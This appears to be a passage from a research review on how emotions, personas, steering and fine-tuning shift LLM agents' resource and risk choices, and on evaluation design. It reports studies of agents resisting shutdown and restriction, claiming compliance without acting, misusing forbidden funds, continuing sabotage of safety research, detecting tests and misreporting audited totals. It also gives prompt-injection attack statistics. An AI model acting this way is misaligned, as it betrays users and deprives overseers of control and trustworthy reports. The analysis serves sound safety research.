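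Under strong fear steering, the same model had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. It wrote "I'm shaking", kept repeating the instruction, and lost track of whether it should pick the better option or the worse one. It finally chose the $100. The text reads more like confusion than a frightened preference for certainty, although the choice would look like such a preference in a table of results. The steering strength was 100, within the range the researchers had selected for this model.

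Steering can also target a trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In a dictator game with $100, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish at first, but stronger steering in that direction made it give more again. Selfishness may therefore not be the opposite of altruism inside the model, and subtracting the altruism vector is not a dependable way to make the model selfish.

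*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vector from the dictator game that also shifts contributions in a public goods game and investments in a trust game. As a placebo test, it applies the vector to numerical puzzles with no social content. If those answers also changed, the vector might just be raising or lowering numbers in general.

### Reasoning as an amplifier

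In 18 of the 23 models that Lin and colleagues tested, emotion vectors caused more drift with chain-of-thought reasoning than without it. In the Qwen3 models, both drift and the number of emotional words increased with the length of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that a small early bias grows because each further reasoning step can reinforce it.

Their random-vector results suggest that this has little to do with emotion. Reasoning also increased drift under random vectors in 19 of the 23 models, and by about as much on average, while aligned drift barely changed. A simpler explanation for both cases is that each word fragment depends on those before it, so a push that changes one early fragment can change the rest of the reasoning. Longer reasoning gives the push more chances to do so.

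Under neutral prompts, though, reasoning had made the lottery choices more rational. Tak and colleagues also tested four requirements of rational choice:

- Completeness: the model gives the same answer when the two options swap places.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: as the chance of the better prize rises, it switches only once from the sure amount to the lottery.
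- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to both options doesn't reverse its preference.

Models with thinking enabled met these requirements more often. Emotional prompts and steering lowered their scores modestly, and stronger versions lowered them more.

The two findings are compatible because these requirements test only whether preferences are consistent. An agent with ρ = 0.8 meets all four while refusing many gambles that would make money on average. Reasoning can therefore make a model's choices both more consistent and easier to shift. When Tak and colleagues steered only the reasoning, the shifts were broadly similar to those from steering both the reasoning and the final answer. Much of the effect in their model therefore seems to come through the written reasoning.

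If so, checking the reasoning might help. Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words that models wrote while steered, and had the models reconsider the answers it flagged. This reduced drift in all five models they tested, but by only 4% to 9%. Qwen3-4B's drift fell from 0.239 to 0.221. They didn't compare this with having the models reconsider the same number of randomly chosen answers, so some of the benefit may come from reconsidering answers at all, rather than from the classifier's choice of which ones.

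### How much depends on the method

Different extraction methods can produce different "fear vectors" for the same model. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared collecting activations for 20 emotions while the model writes emotional stories with collecting them while it reads emotional passages written by someone else. Jeong compared the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

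In all seven models that allowed a comparison, emotion vectors were more distinct when they came from stories the model wrote than from passages it read. In SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the average similarity between emotions was 0.357 with writing and 0.665 with reading. Other differences between the methods may have contributed to this gap, because Jeong averaged ten stories but only three passages per emotion, and took activations from the middle of each story but the end of each passage. Lin and colleagues used activations from the end of texts that the model read, which resembles the reading method that separated emotions less well.

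The choice of layer mattered even more. In SmolLM2, the similarity was 0.960 a quarter of the way through the layers, 0.357 halfway and 0.930 at the end. The 20 emotion vectors from the last layer therefore pointed in almost the same direction. Even with the best settings, happiness and sadness had a similarity of 0.322 in this model, whereas true opposites would have a negative similarity.

Some overlap is unrelated to emotion. Jeong also measured the similarity between neutral factual sentences, which was 0.808 in SmolLM2 and 0.988 in Gemma-3 1B. Nearly all activations in the Gemma model point the same way whatever the text is about, which makes the size of a steering effect hard to compare between models. At similar relative strengths, steering toward happiness moved Llama-3.2 3B's activations by 16 units along the target direction and Gemma-3 1B's by 7,591. Jeong attributes much of this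 gap to the shape of each model's activation space rather than to stronger emotion.

Steering did change the tone of the text. In a test on nine models, which partly overlapped with the set above, an independent classifier detected the expected emotional shift in 37 of 40 cases. But the steering strength at which the text broke down varied widely between models. Jeong tracked this with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model. When the strength rose tenfold, perplexity less than doubled for GPT-2, from 29.8 to 52.1, but rose from 14.9 to 1,870 for Llama-3.2 3B, which no longer wrote coherently. Gemma-3 1B repeated single words, which kept its perplexity low even though the text was useless.

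In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along scales for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, and report that the effects don't rise or fall steadily with steering strength. An experiment at a single strength could therefore find that fear makes an agent cautious, has no effect or leaves it incoherent, depending on the strength chosen. Steering studies of money or resources need to test several strengths, include a random vector at each one and check that the agent can still state the choice it faces.

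## Whether a changed choice shows a changed disposition

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the system prompt forbids it to use money from customers' deposits. With a neutral prompt, the agent reports that it can't pay a bill. Then somebody adds "You are desperate to keep this company alive", and the agent pays the bill with the customers' money. The added sentence changed the agent's choice, but it isn't obvious whether it changed the agent's disposition, revealed one it already had, or led it to play a role.

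### Three explanations

The first explanation is obedience. The model treats the sentence as a request to act desperately, and taking the money satisfies the request.

The second possibility is character prediction. The model has learned from its training text how desperate people act, and it writes what such a person would probably do next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends a general version of this idea, in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. A prompt could then change what the model predicts the Assistant will do, or lead it to simulate a different character.

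The third possibility is that the sentence leads the agent to give more weight to the company's survival or less to the rule. Fear steering had a similar effect in the lotteries, where it made extra money count for less.

Three changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations.

| Change to the experiment | Obedience | Character prediction | Changed weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story replaces the word "desperate" | Little or no shift | A shift if the story makes the character's state clear | A shift if the story affects what matters in the choice |
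| The prompt doesn't mention money or rules | Little shift, unless the request implies one | Whatever such characters usually do, including things nobody asked for | A similar shift in every choice with the same trade-off |
| The prohibition is explicit and firm | The agent keeps to the rule | Depends on whether such a character would break it | Fewer violations, with more of them when the gain is larger |

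Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short everyday stories, such as one about a foul smell, before unrelated moral choices. When the choice had a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, chose the moral option by about 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with an emotionally neutral story, the largest drop in any of the four models tested was 9 points, so most of Llama's shift came from adding a story of any kind. Obedience can't easily explain the drop relative to a neutral story, because the models weren't told to feel or act on an emotion.

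A prompt can also bring out behavior it doesn't mention. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers trained models to link pairs of behaviors, such as a love of owls and a particular favorite tree. When a system prompt mentioned only one behavior of a pair, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of the trained models' answers, and never in the answers of models without the training. Obedience to the prompt doesn't predict this, because the prompt didn't ask for the second behavior. The result also suggests that a prompt's side effects depend on what a particular model has learned to associate with it.

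A question that mentions a behavior can be a poor test of whether a model is disposed to it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test for whether a model encourages drunk driving. In the first version, users asked the model for permission to drive after drinking, and models that reassure users about anything scored high. In the new version, most questions are about ordinary matters, such as how to enjoy a commute, so a model shows the behavior only if it brings up drinking and driving itself. Asking the desperate agent "May I use the deposits?" would have the same flaw as the first version.

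The best evidence on firm prohibitions comes from a study of pressure rather than emotion. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one that could complete the same task, explicitly warned them against the harmful tool, and described its consequences. The safe tool kept returning errors while messages added pressure, such as a shortage of time or resources. The four 2025 models that the paper highlights chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's misuse score reached 79.0%.

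This doesn't rule out obedience, because the pressure messages also demanded that the agent finish the task, so an agent that broke the rule may have obeyed the more insistent of two instructions. Another result casts doubt on the explanation that the agent weighed the consequences differently. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. The name wouldn't have affected an agent that weighed the consequences consistently.

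### The argument from prompt sensitivity

Some researchers conclude from results like these that models have no stable dispositions. The argument resembles situationism, the view in moral psychology that small features of a situation explain human behavior better than character does. Applied to resource acquisition, it has three premises:

1. A model has a stable disposition toward resources only if it acts alike whenever the considerations relevant to the choice are alike.
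2. An emotional sentence doesn't change those considerations, such as the payoffs, the rules and who owns what.
3. Adding such a sentence changes how much models take.

Therefore, models have no stable disposition toward resources.

The third premise is well supported for gambling and haggling but less so for taking what is forbidden, because few experiments measure that. The second premise is doubtful when the sentence is an instruction, because a user who tells a model to pretend to be afraid has given it a reason to answer as a frightened person would. The premise is more plausible when the emotion comes from an irrelevant story.

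The main reply is that the first premise is false, because the same disposition can produce different behavior in different contexts. A glass that survives a fall onto a pillow but shatters on stone was fragile both times. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a similar view from personality psychology, in which behavior depends on both disposition and situation.

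Let P(a | c) be the probability that the model takes action a after reading context c. A prompt changes c, while training changes P. If the payment agent uses the deposits in 0.1% of runs with a neutral prompt and 30% with the desperate sentence, both rates come from the same P. If repeating the experiment gives the same two rates, the agent is stable, even though its behavior varies with the prompt.

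This reply is too easy, because every model with fixed weights has such a function, however erratic. To be useful, the pattern should predict behavior under untried prompts. The pattern across risk personas in the AI race does this fairly well, because one could reasonably guess what an intermediate persona would do. Grok's response to multiplied payoffs is too erratic to support such predictions.

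The rejoinder is that predictability isn't enough for safety. A taste for gambling can reasonably vary with context, but a safety limit is supposed to hold throughout a range of contexts. For the payment agent, the requirement would be

P(uses the deposits | c) ≤ ε for every c in the range,

where ε is a very small number. The range should leave out cases in which the customers have agreed to the payment, because the act is then no longer forbidden. It should include cases in which the agent is desperate, since desperation doesn't give anybody permission. An agent that reliably breaks the limit in 30% of desperate contexts has a stable disposition and an unsafe one. Its stability even helps an attacker, who can count on the sentence working.

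### Testing the desperate agent

The reply and the rejoinder are both right in this case. The agent may have been disposed to use the deposits in such contexts before anybody wrote the desperate sentence, but that is no defense, because the customers lose their money whether the agent was obeying, playing a character or weighing the company's survival too heavily.

The right fix still depends on the explanation. If the agent is obeying the prompt, adding that no role or mood overrides the rule should help. If it is predicting a character, describing somebody who is desperate but scrupulously honest should reduce violations. If it is weighing considerations differently, violations should become more common as the unpaid bill becomes more important, and less common if the agent can ask for a loan instead. An experimenter could run all of these versions with the same account and the same prohibition.

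The crisis warning in DECIDE-SIM comes close to this test, but it appeared during a real shortage, so the effect of the wording alone is unclear. The study's guilt system shows that an emotional sentence can also make agents more likely to obey a rule.

The more recent *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models, including current ones, decisions about their own shutdown, replacement or restriction. A simulated person made the request, and the agent had tools to carry it out. Agents resisted or stalled in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Requests to give up access or computing power met the most resistance, at 69%. These decisions are the closest to resource acquisition, although the agents were keeping something rather than taking it.

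When the consequence was a restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the request fell from 24% to 12%. This was also the only change that reduced the resistance in which agents cited their own fate. Changed weighing and character prediction both predict this kind of response to the stakes, the latter because a character that fears deletion would presumably mind a restriction less. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments on threats had mixed results. A deletion threat increased scheming in Gemini 3 Pro under one system prompt, while a termination notice in another experiment had no clear effect on rule-breaking.

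### What models report and what they do

An easier way to look for a disposition would be to ask the model about itself. This works only if the same disposition governs both its answers and its actions. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), persona prompts changed how models described their self-control but not how much risk they took in a card game. The models might have interpreted the persona differently in the questionnaire and in the game, though.

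In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues addressed this problem with activation steering. In separate sessions, they added the same vector while the model answered questionnaires and while it played. If one internal disposition governed its answers and its play, the vector should have changed both.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3, which are open models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the card game, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and says how many cards it would turn over. Each gain card adds points, but a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In the other game, each pump of a balloon adds money, but the money is lost if the balloon bursts. One questionnaire asks about risky activities such as gambling,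 and the other covers general personality without mentioning risk.

The vectors came from three kinds of material. The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and test had an effect that was in the intended direction and clearly larger than that of random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Actual risk taking | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
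| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

A vector built from trait descriptions therefore made models describe themselves as bolder without making them act more boldly. The vectors built from the models' own choices made them act more boldly without changing how they described themselves, but these didn't capture a general appetite for risk either, since they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game. This may be because the researchers built them by comparing game situations in which the model would go far with those in which it would stop early. The vectors may therefore partly represent a good card layout rather than a willingness to take more risk.

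Only the instructions affected both behavior and self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues then removed from the instructions' vectors any components related to surface features, such as mentions of large quantities, and 32% of the behavioral effect remained. They conclude that the instructions worked mostly through a shortcut. This seems too strong, because one of the instructions is to "flip as many cards as possible". A large quantity is part of what that instruction means, so removing that component also removes some of the instruction's meaning.

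The researchers also combined a vector that changed behavior with the reverse of one that changed self-report. Reported and actual risk then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could, for example, take more risk while describing itself as more cautious. This doesn't show that models develop such a mismatch on their own, but any link between reported and actual risk is too weak to prevent it.

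Finally, Kocielnik and colleagues used the same texts as ordinary system prompts. They compared the change in behavior, b, with the change in self-report, s, through the ratio

b / (|b| + |s|),

which is 0.5 when both change equally. The median was 0.51 for the instructions but only 0.15 for the trait descriptions, so the descriptions changed self-report nearly six times as much as behavior. The researchers take this to mean that the descriptions barely affected behavior. But the ratio says nothing about the size of either change, and another of their results suggests a larger effect. At the standard strength, a thrill-seeking vector changed behavior only about 1% as much as the same description did as a prompt. Trait prompts may thus have changed behavior considerably, which would fit the strong effects of risk personas in the foraging game and the AI race.

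Larger and newer models also have gaps between words and actions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports such a gap in data from March and April 2026. In 43% of SurvAIval's self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the tool log, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

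### Emotion, stated values and chosen actions

Emotion might affect a model's stated values differently from its choice of action, in which case asking about values could miss the effect. In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions*, Onen (2026) tested this possibility with 616 dilemmas, one for each combination of 56 values and 11 areas of life. In one, the director of a political fellowship has to weigh equality against candidates' track records. The model rated how strongly it endorsed the value, then received six possible actions, three that upheld the value and three that violated it.

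Before answering, the model read a short story meant to evoke anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or trust. The prompt named the emotion and included instructions to imagine being the main character, dwell on the emotion and answer "in this state". As in the lottery experiments, a shift in the model's choices could therefore come from following instructions rather than from a changed disposition.

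Onen measured agreement between the endorsements and the actions with an F1 score. The score is 1 if both go against the value in exactly the same dilemmas, and 0 if they never do so in the same dilemma. The table shows the neutral score and the largest change in each direction for three models from 2024.

| Model | Neutral | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.271 | +0.250 (disgust) | None |
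| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.217 | +0.084 (trust) | −0.021 (sadness) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.263 | +0.063 (disgust) | −0.188 (joy) |

The same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Emotion mainly changed the actions Llama selected and the values Qwen stated, while DeepSeek changed modestly in both. An evaluator who asked only about values would have missed most of the effect in Llama and overestimated it in Qwen.

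However, the "action" question asks which action best fits the value, not what the model would do. A model that picks "admit only candidates with a proven track record" as the best expression of equality has probably misunderstood the question, and it hasn't acted against its own values. The neutral scores were also barely above random guessing, which Onen puts at 0.17 to 0.26. The thesis shows that emotional text can change two kinds of answer separately, but it is weak evidence about how an emotional agent would act.

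### A prompted persona and a trained one

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) changes the model's weights. It can therefore change the disposition itself, including what the model does when nobody assigns it a character.

Marks and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, models fine-tuned on insecure code that nobody had requested became harmful in unrelated conversations, but models whose training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code did not. By the same logic, a greedy choice under a greedy persona is weaker evidence of a model's disposition than the same choice under a neutral prompt. The AI race results are also consistent with this, since assigned risk personas changed models' choices far more than people's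 own risk preferences predicted the choices people made.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models prompted to be paranoid played paranoia as a role and mixed in safety disclaimers, while fine-tuned models showed the paranoid bias without being told to.

A changed choice isn't always easy to distinguish from a changed disposition. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, all reflecting one belief, such as that the speaker is incapable. In the three models they tested on factual questions, the "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" versions, even on questions that both could answer correctly. When the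 models had a different role or no system prompt, the trained belief kept 44% to 88% of its effect on a questionnaire. One would expect a changed disposition to persist in this way.

But describing the belief in a prompt reproduced the effects on behavior in 14 of 16 comparisons, so a behavioral test alone may not reveal whether a trait came from training or from the prompt. The questionnaire results did differ once the researchers adjusted for how closely each answer resembled the text supplied to the model. The trained effect remained, but the prompted effect almost disappeared, so the prompted models may have been choosing answers that sounded like their instructions. The trained models still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests.

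An experiment that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, is closer to resource acquisition. An independent researcher trained two of the model's 64 layers on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character's answers about workplace situations. A second model had filtered out the examples with openly malicious intent. The researcher then tested the fine-tuned model in five areas: organizations, a gaming guild, oversight and shutdown, competition, and the allocation of scarce resources. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and for overt misalignment, meaning openly malicious or unsafe intent.

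The power-seeking style also appeared well beyond the workplace. The original model scored low on both measures, but the fine-tuned model averaged 54.4 for power-seeking. When asked how to avoid a shutdown, it recommended a transparent self-audit, alliances, and subtle reminders that it was indispensable.

The researcher concludes that power-seeking generalized without strong misalignment. The scores only partly support this, because misalignment also rose to an average of 46.4. Resource allocation was the only area where misalignment scored higher than power-seeking. If the five areas count equally, the published averages imply scores there of about 53 for misalignment and 46 for power-seeking. In one answer about a fuel shortage, the model sensibly put essential services first but also recommended hiding the extent of the shortage to preserve trust in the leadership.

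The behavior also didn't transfer easily to the original model. The researcher subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to make a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model at its natural strength had almost no effect. At three and five times that strength, power-seeking scores rose sharply, but at the highest strength some answers switched between public-spirited advice and talk of domination. Without a random vector for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this change was power-seeking and how much was general disruption of the model.

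All the tests scored written answers, many of which advised the user on how to gain influence. None gave the model tools or resources of its own. A useful next test would run the fine-tuned model as the payment agent, with access to the forbidden account and a neutral prompt, and compare it with the original model and a version trained on ordinary workplace advice. If only the Machiavellian version used the deposits, its training would have changed its actions as well as its written answers.

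## What an evaluation under one neutral prompt can show

Suppose an evaluator gives the payment agent a neutral prompt, an unpaid bill and access to the customers' deposits, then repeats the test 1,000 times. The agent takes the deposits in 20 runs, or 2%. That figure estimates

r(c₀) = P(takes the deposits | c₀),

where c₀ is that exact prompt, with that bill and those tools. Chance variation between runs leaves a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points either way. More runs would narrow the margin, but they would still measure the same prompt.

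Even if the agent left the deposits alone in all 1,000 runs, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the rate under c₀ was below about 0.3%. The result wouldn't show how the agent behaves when somebody adds to the prompt that the company is desperate.

A company that deploys the agent usually wants to know the rate over all the contexts the agent will meet:

R = Σ w(c)·r(c),

where w(c) is the share of use that happens in context c. The neutral result is a good estimate of R only if r barely changes between contexts, or if nearly all use resembles c₀. The large effects of some emotions and personas make the first condition doubtful.

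### The case for a neutral prompt

A shared prompt makes models easier to compare. If it raises every model's rate by the same amount, the differences between models do not change. But models often respond differently to the same prompt, as they did to the risk personas in the AI race, so a ranking under one prompt may not hold under another.

Cost matters too. Crossing 20 system prompts with 100 scenarios gives 2,000 combinations before any repetition, and a long agent run can be expensive.

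The best argument for testing under a neutral prompt is that it assigns no mood or character, so an agent that breaks an explicit rule can't be obeying one. A neutral test is therefore good at revealing problems, but passing it is weak evidence that an agent has none.

A neutral prompt still depends on what its writer chooses to include. The one in DECIDE-SIM made survival the agent's primary goal. A prompt without that goal could also be called neutral and might have produced a different rate.

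### An invented example with a rare context

A hypothetical agent handles 10,000 tasks a month in which it could take a forbidden resource. The context resembles the neutral test in 95% of them, and in the other 5% a customer writes in a panic about a deadline.

| Context | Tasks | Rate of taking | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the neutral test | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |
| Panicked customer | 500 | 40% | 200 |
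| All | 10,000 | 3.9% | 390 |

The neutral test predicts 200 violations, about half the true number. Slightly more than half of the violations occur in runs with the panicked customers, which a developer who studied only neutral runs would never see.

If panicked customers made up only 0.1% of tasks, the overall rate would be 2.04%, and the neutral test would estimate it almost exactly. The test would still not show that the agent takes the resource in 40% of tasks with panicked customers.

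The 5% in this example has to come from usage records, because no test can measure it. Before launch there are no such records, so any single overall rate depends on a guess about the mix of contexts. Publishing a separate rate for each context avoids the guess.

### An invented example with many prompts

Real contexts don't fall into two neat groups. Suppose instead that an evaluator draws P prompts at random from all those the agent will meet and runs each one n times. The average rate then has a variance of

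σ_b²/P + σ_w²/(Pn).

Here σ_b² is the variance between the prompts' true rates, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

Let the average rate be 10% and the standard deviation between prompts 10 percentage points, so σ_b² = 0.1² = 0.01. Each run has only two outcomes, so the total variance of one run on a random prompt is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Subtracting the part between prompts leaves σ_w² = 0.08. With 1,000 runs on one prompt, the standard error is

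√(0.01/1 + 0.08/1,000) = 0.100,

or 10 points, as large as the rate itself. With 20 prompts and 50 runs each, it is

√(0.01/20 + 0.08/1,000) = 0.024,

or 2.4 points, for the same number of runs.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

The usual formula for 1,000 independent runs also gives about 0.9 points. An evaluator who applied it to the first row would correctly estimate the uncertainty for that one prompt but understate the uncertainty about the average by a factor of ten. The evaluator could not detect the mistake from the data, because runs under one prompt give no information about how much prompts differ.

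The approach in the last row estimates the average most precisely, but it is a poor way to find dangerous prompts. If a prompt leads to violations in 40% of runs, a single run would miss the problem 60% of the time, while 50 runs would almost always include at least one violation.

The calculation assumes a random sample of prompts. Twenty paraphrases of one neutral prompt aren't one, and they would probably understate the error, because paraphrasing changed behavior far less than a new story did in the moral-context experiment. Even a random sample can miss rare prompts. Twenty prompts drawn at random from those in the previous example would include no panicked customer about 36% of the time.

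### Average case and worst case

An average is enough when harms are small and add up. For example, a shop can budget for an agent that sometimes overpays by a few dollars. But one theft of customers' deposits could close the company, so evaluating the payment agent requires a worst-case measure, the highest r(c) among the contexts it could plausibly encounter.

The two measures can give quite different results for the same models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their abilities and risks. It reports both measures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. These are the results for models that reason before acting, without Anthropic's extra detectors for such attacks.

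| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Attack attempts succeeded about 3.5 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded was similar for the two models. The attacks on Fable 5.1 must have worked much better in some scenarios than in others. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success in all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts in each would almost certainly have produced at least one success in every scenario, but nine had none.

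A worst-case figure depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for failures. In a separate injection benchmark in the same system card, the chance of finding a successful attack on Opus 5 was 0.4% with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with 15. A finding of no failures therefore means little without the number of attempts and the search method. Anthropic also describes the coding test as deliberately permissive, since the attacker had trained on the same scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do.

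An unlimited search over personas and emotions has an extra problem, because the worst prompt will probably be something like "You are a thief, so take the deposits". A high rate under that prompt mostly measures obedience, so the evaluator has to decide which prompts the search may include.

### Which moods and characters are realistic

Whether an agent will be prompted with an emotion or persona depends on the deployment and on who can write text that the agent reads. A company might well tell its shopping agent to be cheerful or its sales agent to be firm, because companies also choose a tone for their staff. It is unlikely to tell a payment agent to feel "very high" fear, but a game studio might give that instruction to a character that trades with players.

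Most agents probably encounter more emotion in user messages than in system prompts. Angry or frightened people write to banks and airlines, so testing a payment agent with messages from a distressed user is more realistic than instructing the agent to act distressed. Overdue notices, repeated errors and messages from other agents can also add pressure without any mention of feelings. An average-case test should include all of these in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

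An attacker can send an agent any text, including an elaborate persona, so such prompts belong in a worst-case test even if they make up a tiny share of use. For most products, activation steering belongs in neither a worst-case test nor a test of typical use, because outsiders can't alter the activations of a model that a company runs on its own servers. Steering can still help explain how a change in behavior comes about.

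### How developers and evaluators vary prompts now

Safety testing of frontier models already goes well beyond one neutral prompt. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with "a variety of scaffolds and system prompts" (*System Card*, July 2026), where a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. The broadest test was an automated audit with about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. Another AI model, the investigator, turned each description into a simulated situation. It could write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and start again if an approach failed. A third model judged the transcripts on several dozen measures.

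Anthropic ran each scenario twice, for about 3,200 sessions per model. Using many prompts with few runs of each is a good design for estimating an average, according to the variance formula. Some coding sessions started from real sessions inside the company, and 163 scenarios continued real sessions that offered a good chance to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. Using real sessions makes the tests more like actual use, at least for coding.

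But the audit doesn't estimate R. Its scenarios deliberately include many edge cases, and Anthropic warns that the absolute scores reflect the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores are also averages over all 3,200 sessions. If the payment agent's desperate sentence appeared in 16 of them and always caused a theft, it would add half a percentage point to the overall theft rate.

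The audit also can't easily show what a particular emotion does. The investigator chooses a system prompt to suit the scenario, so an angry persona will tend to appear in scenarios that are already likely to lead to conflict. If the model behaved badly in them, nobody could tell whether the anger or the conflict was the cause.

Some tests hold the task fixed and change the system prompt. In the September system card, Anthropic tested models in long conversations about election-related misuse, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from its chat product. The model underlying Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of cases without the prompt and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91% and 87%, and the older Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and 93%. The margins of error were four to six points, so these results show no clear effect. In the July card, by contrast, Anthropic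 reports that the safety instructions in the product's prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. Both cards compare an empty prompt with a careful one, and other companies that build on Claude write their own prompts.

An average can hide a model's weakness to certain prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model improved on most alignment measures compared with Sonnet 4.6 but became slightly more willing to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears only in some contexts from misalignment that appears everywhere. It lists as a limitation that the context-dependent kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

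Monitoring real use comes closer to measuring R, because the contexts occur in their true proportions. When employees used Opus 5 before its release, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure includes only the attempts the monitor caught, and employees may write different prompts from customers. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a short news item from AIAIAI.FYI, reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use and has auditing agents look for misbehavior.

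Independent evaluators tend to cover fewer kinds of situation in more depth. Before the release of Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The model started the task fresh in one version of the test and took over a task in which sabotage had already begun in the other. In the second version, Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 13.6% of runs for Claude Mythos 5. AISI states that its scenarios were limited and covered no risk other than research sabotage, so the low rate for Opus 5 applies only to a small set of contexts.

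### When the model suspects a test

A neutral prompt is often short. It may name no real company, include no earlier conversation, and put a forbidden resource within easy reach of an agent that needs it. A capable model could reasonably suspect that this is a test. If it does, the result estimates how the model behaves under that prompt when it suspects it is being tested.

Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*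 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure comes from a single test, and a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognize one. In AISI's work on Opus 5, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 9.8% of the runs that started fresh and 2.8% of those that continued earlier sabotage. AISI credits the low rates mainly to new methods for making its environments realistic. But when the researchers showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, it identified the real one 95% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

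Anthropic found something similar in an expense-auditing task whose prompt didn't mention grading. Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would note the overlap, but a tool that translates the model's internal activations into words produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient". The model then reported the double-counted total without a note. The activations came from an early version of the model, and the translations may be inaccurate. Still, the example suggests that a model can take a plain financial task for a test even when nothing in the prompt indicates one.

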